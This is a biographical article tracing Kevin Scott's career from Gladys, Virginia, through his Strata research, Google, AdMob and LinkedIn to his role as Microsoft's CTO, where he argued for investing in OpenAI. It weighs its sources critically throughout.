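# Kevin Scott's career, from rural Virginia to chief technology officer of Microsoft

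## Virginia, Wake Forest and an unfinished doctorate, 1972 to 2003

Kevin Scott (born 1972) is an American software engineer and executive who has been chief technology officer of Microsoft since January 2017. He grew up in Gladys, Virginia, earned degrees in computer science at Lynchburg College and Wake Forest University, and left a doctorate at the University of Virginia unfinished when he joined Google in November 2003. In 2007 he moved to AdMob, a start-up that sold advertising on mobile phones. He returned to Google when it acquired AdMob in 2010, and in 2011 he went to LinkedIn, the professional networking site, to run its engineering. Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, and Microsoft (2017) announced Scott's appointment as chief technology officer on 24 January 2017. At Microsoft he argued for the company's first investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft invested $1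 billion in 2019, and Scott testified about the investment in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

### Gladys

Gladys, in Campbell County in rural central Virginia, had about 250 inhabitants when Scott was a child. In VEDP's *Kevin Scott*, an interview with the head of Virginia's economic development agency, Scott recalled that anyone with a good job worked in one of three big local businesses, which were tobacco farming, furniture manufacturing and textiles. Much of that work has since gone. WAMU's *Microsoft’s Kevin Scott Says He’s ‘Reprogramming the American Dream’* (2020), a public radio introduction to his book of that year, describes a once thriving farm town where advances in technology brought economic turmoil and put many people out of work. This account gives only one cause and no job figures, but Scott himself draws on this background when he discusses automation.

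The men on Scott's father's side worked in construction for three generations. His mother's father farmed until an accident stopped him, then ran an appliance repair business in nearby Brookneal. Scott traces his curiosity about how things work chiefly to this grandfather, a lifelong tinkerer. Neither of Scott's parents went to college.

He came to computers more or less by accident in the early 1980s, when he was between 11 and 13 (his accounts differ). According to CodeNewbie's podcast interview *Kevin Scott*, he saved for two summers to buy his first computer, and his first program was a game. Malik (2019) mentions in *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on the future of software engineering* that the computer came from Radio Shack, an electronics chain. Scott's high school had 240 pupils and graduated about sixty a year, few of whom went on to college. For his senior year he won a place at the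 Central Virginia Governor's School for Science and Technology, which took a couple of pupils from each school in three counties. He took his first proper computer science class there, with a teacher who had a doctorate in computer science education. By 16 or 17 he had decided to become a computer science professor.

### Three universities

University of Lynchburg's *Kevin Scott ’94* lists him in the class of 1994 at what was then Lynchburg College, with a BS in computer science and a fellowship in the honors college. He already wanted to be a professor when he enrolled. He assumed professors could read the *Journal of the ACM*, a leading journal of theoretical computer science, so he tried to read it in the library, but he couldn't. In Microsoft Research's *Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott* (2018), he remembered concluding that he would never be good enough, and carrying on anyway. By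 the time of his doctorate he was reading stacks of papers every week, a skill he came to value more than the research it served.

He also minored in English literature. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend* that his two advisors argued over whether he should do a doctorate in computer science or in literature. He was seriously considering both, but he was tired of having no money and chose computer science, which he called the pragmatic path.

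The date of Scott's master's degree is less certain. Microsoft's official biography, *Kevin Scott*, lists an MS in computer science from Wake Forest, in North Carolina, but no year. The date of 1998 comes from Clay's *Who is the CTO of Microsoft?* (2024), a profile on the site of a company that sells contact data. It also lists him as a software engineer from 1994 to 1996 and a consultant at Wake Forest for the next two years. This is thin evidence by itself, but 1998 is probably right because the University of Virginia's *Professor’s ‘Work Harder’ Mantra Propels Alum into Microsoft’s Leadership Ranks* dates his doctoral work from 1998 to 2003.

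Scott's advisor at Virginia was Jack Davidson, a computer science professor later known for his work on cybersecurity. They met every two weeks, and however much Scott had done, Davidson told him to work harder. Scott took this as advice to be clear about what he was trying to accomplish and objective about the effort it would take. Scott also held an Intel Foundation doctoral fellowship during these years.

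Clay's profile also says that Scott had a research internship at Microsoft in 2001. Davidson, a better source on this point, told the University of Virginia that the two of them worked together at Microsoft that year, when Scott was an intern and Davidson was on sabbatical in the company's research division. Scott became Microsoft's chief technology officer some sixteen years later.

### Strata

The research that occupied most of Scott's doctorate began in 2000 on a train to Charlottesville, as he and Davidson returned from a conference. Scott had presented a joint paper there, and the two had heard Mike Smith of Harvard speak about dynamic optimization, in which software observes a program as it runs and uses the resulting information to make the program faster, smaller or more power-efficient. On the train they spent hours filling a notebook with other uses for the idea, including security.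 By their next meeting Scott had a working system to show.

The system was Strata, and the technique behind it is software dynamic translation, which means changing a program's machine instructions while it runs, by means of a software layer between the program and the processor. Other groups had built such layers already, mostly for a single job. The chip maker Transmeta used one to run programs written for Intel processors on a chip of quite different design. Scott and Davidson, in *Strata*, their 2001 description of the system, set out to build a general kit instead, one that a researcher could adapt to a new purpose or a new processor without starting again. It works in a loop:

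1. Strata captures the program's state. This includes the address of the next instruction and the contents of the registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values in use.
2. It looks in a cache, an area of memory set aside for the purpose, for an existing translation of the code at that address. If there is one, it goes straight to step 4.
3. If there is none, it starts a new fragment in the cache. It fetches the program's instructions one at a time, decodes them and translates them into the fragment, usually until it reaches a branch, an instruction that can send the program somewhere else.
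4. It restores the program's state and the processor runs the fragment. At the end of the fragment a short piece of code hands control back to Strata, along with the next address, and the loop starts over.

This loop does not change what the program does by default. It becomes useful when a researcher replaces one of its functions. The system had 19 of these functions and about 5,000 lines of C, roughly half of them specific to one type of processor.

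Scott and Davidson's simplest example was a defence against stack smashing, then a common form of attack. A program keeps temporary data in a region of memory called the stack. If it copies input there without checking the length, an attacker can send too much, include instructions in it and get the processor to run them with the program's privileges. The defence took a few lines of code, which replaced the function that fetches instructions with one that first checks whether the address is inside the stack. If it is, Strata stops the program; otherwise it fetches the instruction as usual. Strata has to fetch an instruction before the processor can run it, so the planted code never runs. Because translations stay in the cache, Strata checks legitimate code when translating it and need not check it again on every run.

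As an example, they timed a monitor for system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or a network connection. Harmful code nearly always needs these calls to do damage. The monitor checks each call before it runs and blocks any that break a set policy. The test policy banned only exec, the call that runs another program, which was enough to stop two known attacks on the Solaris operating system. On average, programs took 1.32 times as long to run under the translation layer as without it, so a 10-second job took about 13.2 seconds. Strata was about as slow with no policy, so nearly all of the slowdown came from translation rather than the security check. A policy that examined the contents of every message a program sent would require more computation.

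An earlier system, Janus, had monitored system calls with less overhead. Scott and Davidson pointed out that it did so by not monitoring the most frequent calls and by relying on a nonstandard tracing facility in the operating system, and Strata didn't need to do either. In a companion report, *Software Security Using Software Dynamic Translation* (2001), they also stressed that the method works on the finished program, so a user can apply it to untrusted software without having the source code. They were less sure that Strata would be easy to port to new hardware. It ran on two processor families at the time, and another group had done the work for one of them. In Scott and Davidson's experience, it took three or four to expose all the hidden dependencies.

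### The cost of translation

Whether any of this was practical depended on speed. Scott and Davidson later worked with three computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh to measure what was taking the time. They ran ten programs from SPECint2000, a standard set of benchmarks, on a Sun workstation with a 400 MHz UltraSPARC-II processor, and added their fixes for the delays one after another.

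| Strata configuration | Average slowdown | Running time of a 10-second program |
|---|---|---|
| No fragment linking | 22.9x | 229 seconds |
| Fragment linking | 4.1x | 41 seconds |
| Linking and a branch cache | 1.7x | 17 seconds |
| Linking, branch cache and fast returns | 1.3x | 13 seconds |

In the basic loop, control returns to Strata after every fragment, and Strata has to save and restore the program's state each time. Fragment linking removes most of these returns. Once a branch's destination is in the cache, Strata rewrites the end of the fragment to jump there directly. In the worked example, that alone saves 188 seconds.

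Linking cannot help when the program determines a jump's destination only on reaching the jump. This happens whenever a function returns to the code that called it, and often when a program chooses among many cases. Each of these jumps still required a full trip through Strata, which took about 250 processor cycles. The branch cache is a table, with 512 entries in the main test, that matches recent destinations to their translations. A successful lookup took about 15 cycles. On a 400 MHz processor, ten million such jumps would take a little over 6 seconds through Strata and less than half a second with successful cache lookups.

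Fast returns also avoid the lookup. Strata alters each function call so that the return address it stores already points into the cache, and the return then runs as an ordinary instruction. This is safe only if the program doesn't change its return addresses. Well-behaved programs don't, but stack-smashing attacks usually overwrite one, so this optimization fits poorly with the security work. Fast returns without the branch cache averaged 1.8x, slightly worse than the branch cache alone.

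The team also tried having the compiler predict a program's busiest paths and load them in advance. On a different machine, this improved on linking alone by an average of 15%. The gain was limited because programs tended to leave the predicted paths early. When the results were published in 2004, Scott was listed as an author at Google in New York, but his e-mail address was still at Virginia.

Strata remained in use after Scott left. Davidson told the University of Virginia in 2017 that it had been a key component of security systems his group built for the US Air Force and for the research agency of the American intelligence services, though its move into commercial products was still unfinished. But Scott told Microsoft Research in 2018 that he did not know whether the research had ever had a huge impact, and that he was proudest of having written software other researchers still used.

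### Leaving without the degree

Before joining Google, Scott was a visiting researcher and instructor at the University of Göttingen in Germany. By then he had begun to doubt the career he had wanted since his teens. In *How a 3 Trillion+ Company Thinks About AI* (2025), a talk to start-up founders, he said he had been living on $18,000 a year and trying to help support his mother and brother, while doing work that fascinated him but almost nobody else. He described the routine to Sequoia Capital as spending six months on a paper that improved results on an artificial benchmark by 3%.

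That understates the Strata measurements, where the improvement was more than seventeenfold. But the gain came from reducing a delay that the translation layer itself had introduced, and the average program still ran slower than it would have without the layer. In 2017 he gave his old university a gentler account, saying that teaching students and preparing papers had given him the confidence to go into industry. He gave all these accounts many years after the event, and the lack of money and the wish for more impact recur in the later ones.

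Scott told CodeNewbie that he had written a good part of his dissertation when he started at Google, and that he assured Davidson he would finish it over the winter holidays and defend it in the spring. But he became absorbed in the new job and never went back to the dissertation. He said several colleagues had made the same promise and broken it the same way.

Scott therefore has no doctorate, and published descriptions differ mainly in how they express this. Microsoft's biography says he "has completed most of his Ph.D.", which fairly reflects his years of research and partial dissertation but does not specify how much was missing. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *AdMob Hires Scott from Google*, a report of his 2007 move, says he took leave from the program to join Google. That matches what he intended in 2003, but it does not establish that the university granted a formal leave, and by 2007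 it made his return sound more likely than it was. Clay uses "All But Dissertation", the academic term for a student who has met every other requirement. This may well be correct, but it is more exact than Scott's own account supports. Others write that he dropped out, which is misleading because, although he never finished, he seems never to have decided to quit. Albergotti (2023), *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead*, at first misstated his degree status, and the news site Semafor corrected the profile to say that he had completed most of the PhD.

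## Engineering at Google, AdMob and LinkedIn, 2003 to 2017

### Google

Scott got his job at Google by sending in a résumé cold. He told Sequoia Capital that Craig Nevill-Manning, who had just gone to New York to open the company's first remote engineering office, replied to it. Nearly all of Scott's interviewers seemed to be compiler specialists like him, which made conversation easy, though he then worked on nothing close to compilers. He also helped with Google's early efforts to set up remote engineering centres, according to a biography published by Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science teaching.

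In *How a 3 Trillion+ Company Thinks About AI*, Scott said that many of his new colleagues were drawn to interesting problems that would never matter much, a habit he recognised from his own research. He looked for a problem that would matter, even if it was dull, and found one in ad review. At the time a person had to check every ad before Google ran it, and the company couldn't hire reviewers fast enough. Much of the checking was mechanical. For instance, an ad could not use superlatives or end in three exclamation marks, and software can catch both with regular expressions, which are short patterns describing the text to look for. Other rules were harder to automate, such as the ban on showing adult ads for unrelated searches. Scott's system combined simple patterns, a little machine learning and a lot of supporting code to move ads through the queue.

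He said the ads stuck in that queue were worth $50 million a day, and that the system soon saved Google about $1 billion in operating costs. The first figure can't be lost revenue in any ordinary sense, because it comes to more than $18 billion a year and Google's total revenue in 2005 was about $6 billion. He may have meant advertisers' budgets, or misremembered after twenty years.

The Google Founders' Award he won for this work is better documented. MediaPost's *Senior Engineer Leaves Google To Become AdMob's 'Quality Guru'*, a trade report from October 2007, dates the award to 2005 and describes it as the company's highest honour for employees. Mobile Marketing Magazine attributes it to his early work on automating the quality assessment of ads. That fits the review system better than predicting what people will click, the problem he is more often associated with.

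An ad-quality system decides which ads appear beside search results, and in what order, largely by predicting clicks. The highest bid is a poor guide when advertisers pay only for clicks, because an ad that nobody clicks earns nothing. Suppose one florist bids $2 a click and a predicted 1% of viewers will click, while another bids $1 and the prediction is 4%. A thousand showings would bring in about $20 from the first florist and $40 from the second, so in the simplest version of such a system the second florist gets the better place. The person searching is also more likely to see something useful.

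Google's version was more elaborate. Icev (2008) explained in *Online Machine Learning Testing == Extreme Testing*, a post on the company's software testing blog, that an ad could lose rank because few people clicked on it, because the page it linked to was irrelevant or because users disliked its content. The system drew on hundreds of signals and had milliseconds to make each prediction. One method Icev described gives every signal a weight, adds up the weighted signals and converts the total into a probability. It then compares that probability with what happened and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

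Scott ran the click-prediction team for a while, and by 2007 he was a senior engineering manager leading the ads quality engineers. He had also directed teams working on search results, helped with two acquisitions and set up an annual summit for university faculty. He later described the click predictor as a fairly simple algorithm on hugely complicated infrastructure. He said it was possibly the most valuable machine learning system in the world, but useless for anything except predicting clicks on those particular ads.

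### AdMob

Malik reports that when Scott left Google for AdMob in 2007, his colleagues joked that he would be back, either because he would miss Google or because Google would buy the start-up. Google later bought AdMob.

AdMob was a mobile ad network, which sold advertising space for the makers of phone apps and mobile websites. These publishers often had no good way to sell the space themselves, and few advertisers wanted to negotiate with thousands of small publishers. AdMob concentrated on advertisers who wanted an immediate response and often bought space by auction, paying for each click. This was close to the business Scott already knew, and he has said that he joined partly because he could be useful on advertising at once while he learned everything else about running a start-up.

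AdMob had about 60 employees, half of them in engineering, and had served nearly 1.6 billion ads in September 2007. As vice president of engineering, Scott was responsible for the software and hardware that delivered them. AdMob's head of marketing, Jason Spero, told MediaPost that Scott had already been through some of the challenges the company was just learning about, and would be a calming influence. But Scott found that what he had learned at a giant company did not always apply at AdMob, which was much smaller and still faced many infrastructure problems that Google had solved.

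He had expected phones to take over much of what people did on computers, and reasoned that app makers would need ways to reach users and earn money. Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007 and the trade press reported Scott's move that October, although he has placed this right before the iPhone. The App Store did not open until July 2008, however, and apps were the part of his prediction that mattered most to AdMob.

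By the time of the sale, AdMob was serving 10.2 billion ads a month, according to Sarno's *Los Angeles Times* report *Google bets big on mobile advertising in $750-million acquisition of AdMob*. The average load had risen from about 600 ads a second to nearly 4,000 in about two years. Scott remembers everything about the business doubling every four and a half months, and a constant struggle to keep the infrastructure running. But the ad counts doubled roughly every nine months. At Scott's rate, they would have reached more than 60 billion a month. His figure may fit revenue, or a shorter early period.

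On 9 November 2009, Google announced that it would buy AdMob for $750 million in stock. AP (2009) quoted an analyst who estimated that AdMob's revenue that year would not exceed $60 million, which would make the price more than twelve times annual sales. Another analyst was surprised that Google had not developed more of the technology itself. Susan Wojcicki, then Google's vice president of product management, said the company did not want to wait for its own engineers to build a system as good as AdMob's. Her statement is the closest thing to an outside assessment of what Scott's team had built, though she had reason to praise a company Google was buying.

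The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition regulators, then investigated the deal for six months. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission Concerning Google/AdMob* (2010) called the decision difficult because Google and AdMob were the two leading mobile ad networks, saw each other as their main competitor, and had made business decisions in response to each other. Apple's entry into the market changed the outcome. Apple bought Quattro Wireless, the third-largest network, in December 2009 and then introduced its own network, iAd. Most of AdMob's revenue came from the iPhone, where Apple controlled both the software tools and the terms for developers. The commissioners concluded that AdMob's past success there was a poor predictor of its future strength, and on 21 May 2010 they voted 5-0 to close the investigation.

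Scott returned to Google to run mobile ads engineering, which included integrating AdMob. He stayed less than nine months and was one of several people to leave soon after the sale. AdMob's founder, Omar Hamoui, left after five months, and MediaPost's *Google Loses AdMob Head* names two more of the start-up's executives who had also left.

### Vice president at LinkedIn

In February 2011 Scott joined LinkedIn as vice president of engineering. A year later he was promoted to senior vice president, reporting to the chief executive, Jeff Weiner, according to Voice&Data's *LinkedIn promotes Kevin Scott as senior VP*. Later articles tend to give him the senior title from the start or call him LinkedIn's top engineer in 2011, but the company already had an engineering chief, David Henke, who had come from Yahoo in 2009. Scott has said that he helped LinkedIn go public while running its engineering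 and operations, but the company went public in May 2011, only three months after he joined.

LinkedIn's shares more than doubled on the first day of its flotation, which valued the company at nearly $9 billion. But hundreds of its engineers spent the following months struggling to keep the site running, according to Ashlee Vance's Bloomberg Businessweek article, *Inside the Coding Freeze That Saved LinkedIn* (2013).

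Part of the trouble was a program called Leo, which served every page on LinkedIn from a single database when the site opened in 2003. This was simple at first, but as the site grew, Leo became hard to debug and release, and it often crashed. Engineers began to move Leo's functions into separate services in about 2008, according to *How LinkedIn Scaled* (Clemm, 2015), a history by one of the company's engineering managers. A service is a smaller program that does one job, such as supplying the details of a member's profile, and a team can change it without touching the rest of the site. LinkedIn had more than 150 services by 2010.

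But Leo was still there, and LinkedIn released a new version only once every two weeks. Infrequent releases tend to be large, so when something breaks there are many possible causes. Jay Kreps, one of LinkedIn's senior engineers, remembered staying well past midnight to deal with what had gone wrong. The company treated these nights as an event, with food and drink, and Kreps later missed the camaraderie, though not the lost sleep.

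### Operation InVersion

In November 2011 Scott and other senior engineers decided to stop all work on new features for two months and work on the underlying systems instead. They called the freeze Operation InVersion. LinkedIn had gone public six months earlier, and the engineers had to tell management that nothing new would appear while investors were watching closely. "It was a scary thing," Scott told Vance. He believed something better would come of it, but he wasn't sure.

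The central change was that engineers worked on one shared code line, usually called the trunk. The common alternative is for teams to work on separate copies of the code, called branches, and combine them before a release. The longer the copies stay separate, the more they conflict, and the conflicts all appear just before the release. On a shared line, engineers add small changes often and quickly find out if one clashes with someone else's work. But one bad change can affect everybody, so the method depends on good automated tests. *The Evolution of Continuous Delivery at Scale @ Linkedin*, a 2014 conference talk by the LinkedIn engineer Toy, lists the shared line, independent releases for each service and a drive towards zero test failures as the changes that began with InVersion.

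Once the tools were in place, an engineer could write a new service, run automated checks for bugs and problems with existing features, and then release it straight to the live site. Teams of people at Google and Facebook still reviewed changes before release, but Scott said of LinkedIn, "Humans have largely been removed from the process." LinkedIn also built systems for A/B testing, in which engineers show some users a new version of a page and others the old one, then compare how the two groups behave.

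Vance's article describes the new tools as "artificial intelligence code checkers", but this is probably a loose name for automated tests rather than an early sign of Scott's later work in AI. Toy and Clemm do not mention AI in connection with the project, and Vance's longer article that month, *LinkedIn: Silicon Valley's Possibly Unhealthy Need for Speed* (2013), refers only to automated systems.

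By April 2013 LinkedIn was making major upgrades to its site three times a day. That is 30 releases in ten working days, compared with one for Leo earlier. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the freeze, because the old figure covers only Leo while the new one covers the whole site, and because LinkedIn kept improving its tools after the two months ended. By the time of Toy's talk, the company could release any part of the system at any time.

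### Whether the freeze "saved" LinkedIn

The claim that Scott saved LinkedIn comes essentially from one source, Vance's article. Business Insider's *Meet The Engineer Who Saved LinkedIn* (2013), which credits him with rescuing its systems "from the brink of destruction", is a summary of that article. Vance used the word "saved" in the headline, but the article described tired engineers and overloaded systems at a company whose business was thriving. LinkedIn was worth $18 billion by then. Vance called its engineering agility key to that valuation, but did not show how much of the increase came from faster releases rather than from a growing membership and paying recruiters.

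If any project ended the site's constant outages, it was probably an earlier one. In 2009, when Scott was still at AdMob, LinkedIn went completely offline every Thursday afternoon while engineers installed new features and fixed bugs. Henke, who had just joined, ordered an end to this and temporarily barred all updates. WIRED's *LinkedIn Turns 20. Its Next Career Move* (2023) describes several weeks of round-the-clock work in which engineers rewrote code, redesigned data storage and replaced expensive hardware, until they could update the site without taking it down.

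Henke's success led to the problem that InVersion had to solve. Nobody wanted to be the person who knocked LinkedIn offline again, so teams became cautious, and hundreds of people sat in meetings to approve launches. "Terrible memories," said Mohak Shroff, a senior engineer at the time and later LinkedIn's engineering chief. Shroff describes the freeze as a cure for slowness, while Vance makes it sound more like a response to an emergency. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a site can stay up for its users while every release is miserable for its engineers. But neither gives much reason to think LinkedIn would have failed without the freeze.

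Vance's shorter article also lists two systems among the modern software LinkedIn adopted under Scott. One is Voldemort, which stores data across many machines so that the failure of one doesn't lose it. Scott cannot be credited with it, because the programmer Simon Willison noted its public release on 17 January 2009, two years before Scott arrived. The other is Kafka, which carries records of activity, such as page views, from the programs that produce them to the programs that use them. It grew out of a problem with "People You May Know", a feature launched in 2007. LinkedIn had too little computing capacity to vary the suggestions much, so members kept seeing the same names, and the company needed a way to count how often each suggestion had appeared. LinkedIn made Kafka open source in 2011, before the freeze began, so neither system came out of InVersion.

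The same goes for the break-up of Leo. In a case study for IT Revolution (2023), Gene Kim, who writes about software organisations, compares the 150 services of 2010 with more than 750 after the freeze. Clemm's dates show that the larger number is from 2015 and that the break-up began about three years before Scott joined. Two months of work did not create these services, though better release tools probably made so many of them easier to manage.

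Accounts of the project credit different people. According to WIRED, Henke approached Shroff during a smoke break in 2011 and asked for a way through the logjam. Shroff wanted 30 people for six months, and Henke offered 300 people for six weeks. WIRED's account doesn't mention Scott. Yet when LinkedIn promoted him in February 2012, only three months after the freeze began, Weiner said Scott had "spearheaded the effort to re-architect our software development and deployment process". Promotion announcements are meant to flatter, but this one came long before the press made the project famous.

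Most likely, Henke authorised the freeze, Shroff organised much of the work, and Scott led it as vice president and answered for it to management. Vance also names Shroff and Dan Grillo, another senior director, as key figures. Scott deserves credit for backing a risky decision that made LinkedIn's engineers much faster. Shroff called 2012 and the years after it some of the most productive in the company's history.

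Some of Scott's peers doubted that such speed was useful. Mike Abbott, a venture capitalist and former Twitter engineer, admired the technical feat but called updating several times a day "silly". Jonathan Heiliger, who had run technical operations at Facebook, warned that engineers could lose sight of how constant experiments felt to users. He recalled Mark Zuckerberg demanding rounded corners on every image on Facebook. The change slowed the site by 10%, and Facebook reversed it a couple of months later. Heiliger still trusted Scott to find a sensible balance. Many LinkedIn users complained to Vance of clutter, and Shroff replied that the design was deliberate and followed their feedback. LinkedIn could use the new tools to measure which version of a page kept people engaged, but engagement didn't necessarily mean that people liked the page.

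### The years after the freeze

LinkedIn still had serious failures after it sped up its releases. In 2012, with Scott now senior vice president, a data breach exposed the personal information of millions of users, just as the company had begun to add stronger protection. LinkedIn's mobile apps were also buggy and disjointed at a time when more people were visiting the site by phone. In 2014 the company started over, retraining large groups of engineers and putting them on one floor for a year to rewrite the mobile code. The new app came out in 2015. WIRED attributes none of this to Scott personally, though he was running engineering at the time.

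By the end of 2015 LinkedIn had more than 400 million members and ran three main data centres, so the site could stay up if one failed. Kafka was carrying over a trillion messages a day. Scott's responsibilities had grown to cover operations as well as engineering, as they had at AdMob.

In 2013 he also told Vance that LinkedIn would be able to use its records of people's jobs and skills to spot economic trends early and advise people on their careers. He gave the example of tracking where welders were moving and what skills the successful ones were learning.

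His last job at LinkedIn was senior vice president of infrastructure. Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016 and made him chief technology officer in January 2017, when it still described his infrastructure role as new.

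## Joining Microsoft and the case for investing in OpenAI, 2017 to 2019

### A new post

In June 2016, Microsoft began buying LinkedIn for $26.2 billion, by far its largest acquisition. It appointed Scott chief technology officer about seven weeks after the deal closed, as Schwartz noted in *Microsoft Taps Chief LinkedIn Engineer as Its CTO* (2017). The company already had several dozen chief technology officers, according to Fortune (2017), but those in the business units reported to their unit heads. Scott's post was new and covered the whole company. He joined the senior leadership team and reported to the chief executive, Satya Nadella.

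Microsoft's announcement described the job only as driving "strategic, cross-company initiatives" and did not mention AI. Nadella first wanted Scott to integrate the newly acquired LinkedIn with Microsoft's own business software, Office 365 and Dynamics 365. Scott was an obvious choice because he had run LinkedIn's engineering.

Scott also kept his infrastructure job at LinkedIn and stayed on its executive management team. Microsoft set no end date for this double role, and it is unclear when his LinkedIn duties stopped. By January 2018, he was helping to decide how much computing power Microsoft should give OpenAI.

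### OpenAI as a customer

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. It first rented computing power from Amazon. In August 2016 Altman negotiated $50 million of computing over three years from Microsoft, and OpenAI moved most of its work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Much of what is known about the next three years comes from more than 200 court documents that GeekWire reviewed in early 2026. Musk's lawyers chose many of them to support his lawsuit, so they are a partial record.

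In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with the latest graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, to build a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made this a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google.

By January 2018 OpenAI was asking for another $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits, and no team at Microsoft wanted to pay for them. Nadella complained that Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing that helped its own work. According to PC Gamer, Scott replied that he was "highly skeptical" of an imminent breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He wrote that he did not see what Microsoft would get for the money and that OpenAI was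 treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

Still, he saw a risk in refusing. OpenAI was very quickly gaining credibility among AI researchers, and he thought it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticize Azure as it left. He would have liked OpenAI to recommend Azure, but he was not sure this alone was worth the price.

### The email of 7 March 2018

Two months later OpenAI was pitching a commercial arm instead. Musk had left its board in February. On 7 March Scott wrote to Nadella and others: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He added that he couldn't imagine, "ideologically", that they had funded an open effort to bring machine learning talent together so that OpenAI could then build a "closed, for profit thing on its back".

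Scott was guessing what the donors thought, and he was at best half right about Musk. According to OpenAI, Musk had demanded majority ownership and absolute control of a proposed for-profit company in autumn 2017, and the other founders had refused. Musk later testified that he had supported a for-profit arm but objected to letting it overshadow the nonprofit. On either account, he already knew that OpenAI was considering a business. The email is therefore good evidence of how the plan looked to a well-informed outsider in 2018, but not of what the donors had agreed to.

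### Dinner in Menlo Park

Later that year Scott had dinner with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive, at the Flea Street Cafe in Menlo Park, California. He recounted the dinner in court in 2026, and GeekWire reported his testimony from the court's audio feed. At the dinner, Scott learned that Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and OpenAI donor, was investing in the new for-profit entity and joining the nonprofit's board. Hoffman was a friend of Scott's and sat on Microsoft's board. OpenAI was raising $500 million, and Altman was leaving Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, to run OpenAI full time.

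Scott also heard about the capped-profit structure, which OpenAI announced in March 2019. It limited investors' returns and left a nonprofit in control. If the cap were 20 times the investment, for instance, someone who put in $1 billion could take out no more than $20 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Scott had never seen anything like it and called it "surprising and interesting".

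Hoffman's decision settled Scott's question for only one donor, and Scott testified that he had never spoken to Musk. After the dinner, he said, Microsoft still had a great deal of technical, financial, legal and governance checking to do before deciding whether to invest. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, he visited OpenAI's offices and saw a robot that could solve a Rubik's cube, which was interesting but had no obvious connection with Microsoft's business.

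### "That was a mistake"

By the following summer he was arguing for the investment. The best record of his reasons is *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), an email he sent to Nadella and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates on 12 June. It became public through the Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, with most of its four pages blacked out.

Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and of Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, while they were competing over what he called game-playing stunts. The game-playing systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024), Confino takes the remark about stunts as a reference to DeepMind's work on the board game Go. But the readable part of the email does not name a game, and the description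 fits OpenAI's Dota 2 project just as well.

The laboratories had built chips, networks, data centres and software to train very large models. Scott changed his mind when he saw them use the same infrastructure for models that process language. Microsoft couldn't easily copy the results. Scott started to look for the gaps between Google and Microsoft in training models, and wrote that he "got very, very worried".

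His example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train the model because its training infrastructure was not good enough. Scott added that Google had had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started. By the time Microsoft finished, Google had had about a year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models.

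Google had half of that one-year lead simply because it invented the model first. The rest came from problems with Microsoft's own machines and software, which Microsoft could work to fix. If Microsoft had been able to train the model in two weeks, Google's lead would have been about six and a half months.

Scott's figure of a year is an estimate, and he gave no dates. Google published BERT in October 2018, eight months before he wrote, so he was assuming that Google had the model working internally well before publication. It probably did, but he could not observe this directly. His figure of six months for Microsoft is more reliable because he was describing his own company. It includes the time Microsoft took to "hack together the capability" to train such a model, so training a second one of the same size should have been faster.

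Scott could already see effects in Google's products. Models like BERT had just gained Google 10 percentage points on one measure of how well search engines answer questions, and he thought the auto-complete in Gmail was "getting scarily good". Microsoft had very smart people in its Bing, vision and speech teams, he wrote, but their deep learning groups were very small and had limited ambitions. Even with more money, those groups would need time to learn to work at larger scale. He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

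Scott did not take back his doubts about AGI in the public parts of his June 2019 email. In January 2018 he had doubted that OpenAI was about to make a great discovery. Now he was asking what a company has to build to train the largest models, which mattered to Microsoft whether or not AGI was near.

Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, that evening. He called it a "very good email that explains, why I want us to do this", and said it also explained why Microsoft would then make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. His wording suggests that he had already made up his mind, and Microsoft announced the deal less than six weeks later, so Scott's email probably did more to explain the decision to others than to prompt it. Confino, however, writes that the exchange would ultimately "kick-start" Microsoft's AI investment.

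### The board memo

Gates was one of those who still needed persuading. Nadella said in a deposition that Gates had been clear in "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should develop the technology itself. According to Nadella, he and Scott drove the final decision. They had concluded that OpenAI's GPT series of large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

That same June, Scott and Hood formally asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. Scott warned in their confidential memo that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. In an appendix he addressed Gates's preferred option, a programme of Microsoft's own, which he wrote would be "time-consuming and risky" without OpenAI because Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent".

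The strategic argument was that Azure needed what Scott called a "frontier AI workload". A workload is whatever a customer runs on a cloud company's machines. Most customers run things the machines can already handle, so the cloud company learns little from them about what to build next. A customer training the world's largest models keeps running into limits, such as a slow network between the chips or a single machine failure that stops a job involving thousands of machines. The cloud company then knows what to fix and can sell the improved system to everyone else. Microsoft had no such customer, whereas Google had its own AI laboratories.

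The new plan also answered the objection Scott and Nadella had raised in January 2018, that Microsoft was renting hardware to OpenAI and learning nothing from it. Learning was now a large part of what Microsoft was paying for. Microsoft also now saw OpenAI's need for huge amounts of computing power as a reason to invest, though in 2017 it had been a reason to turn OpenAI down.

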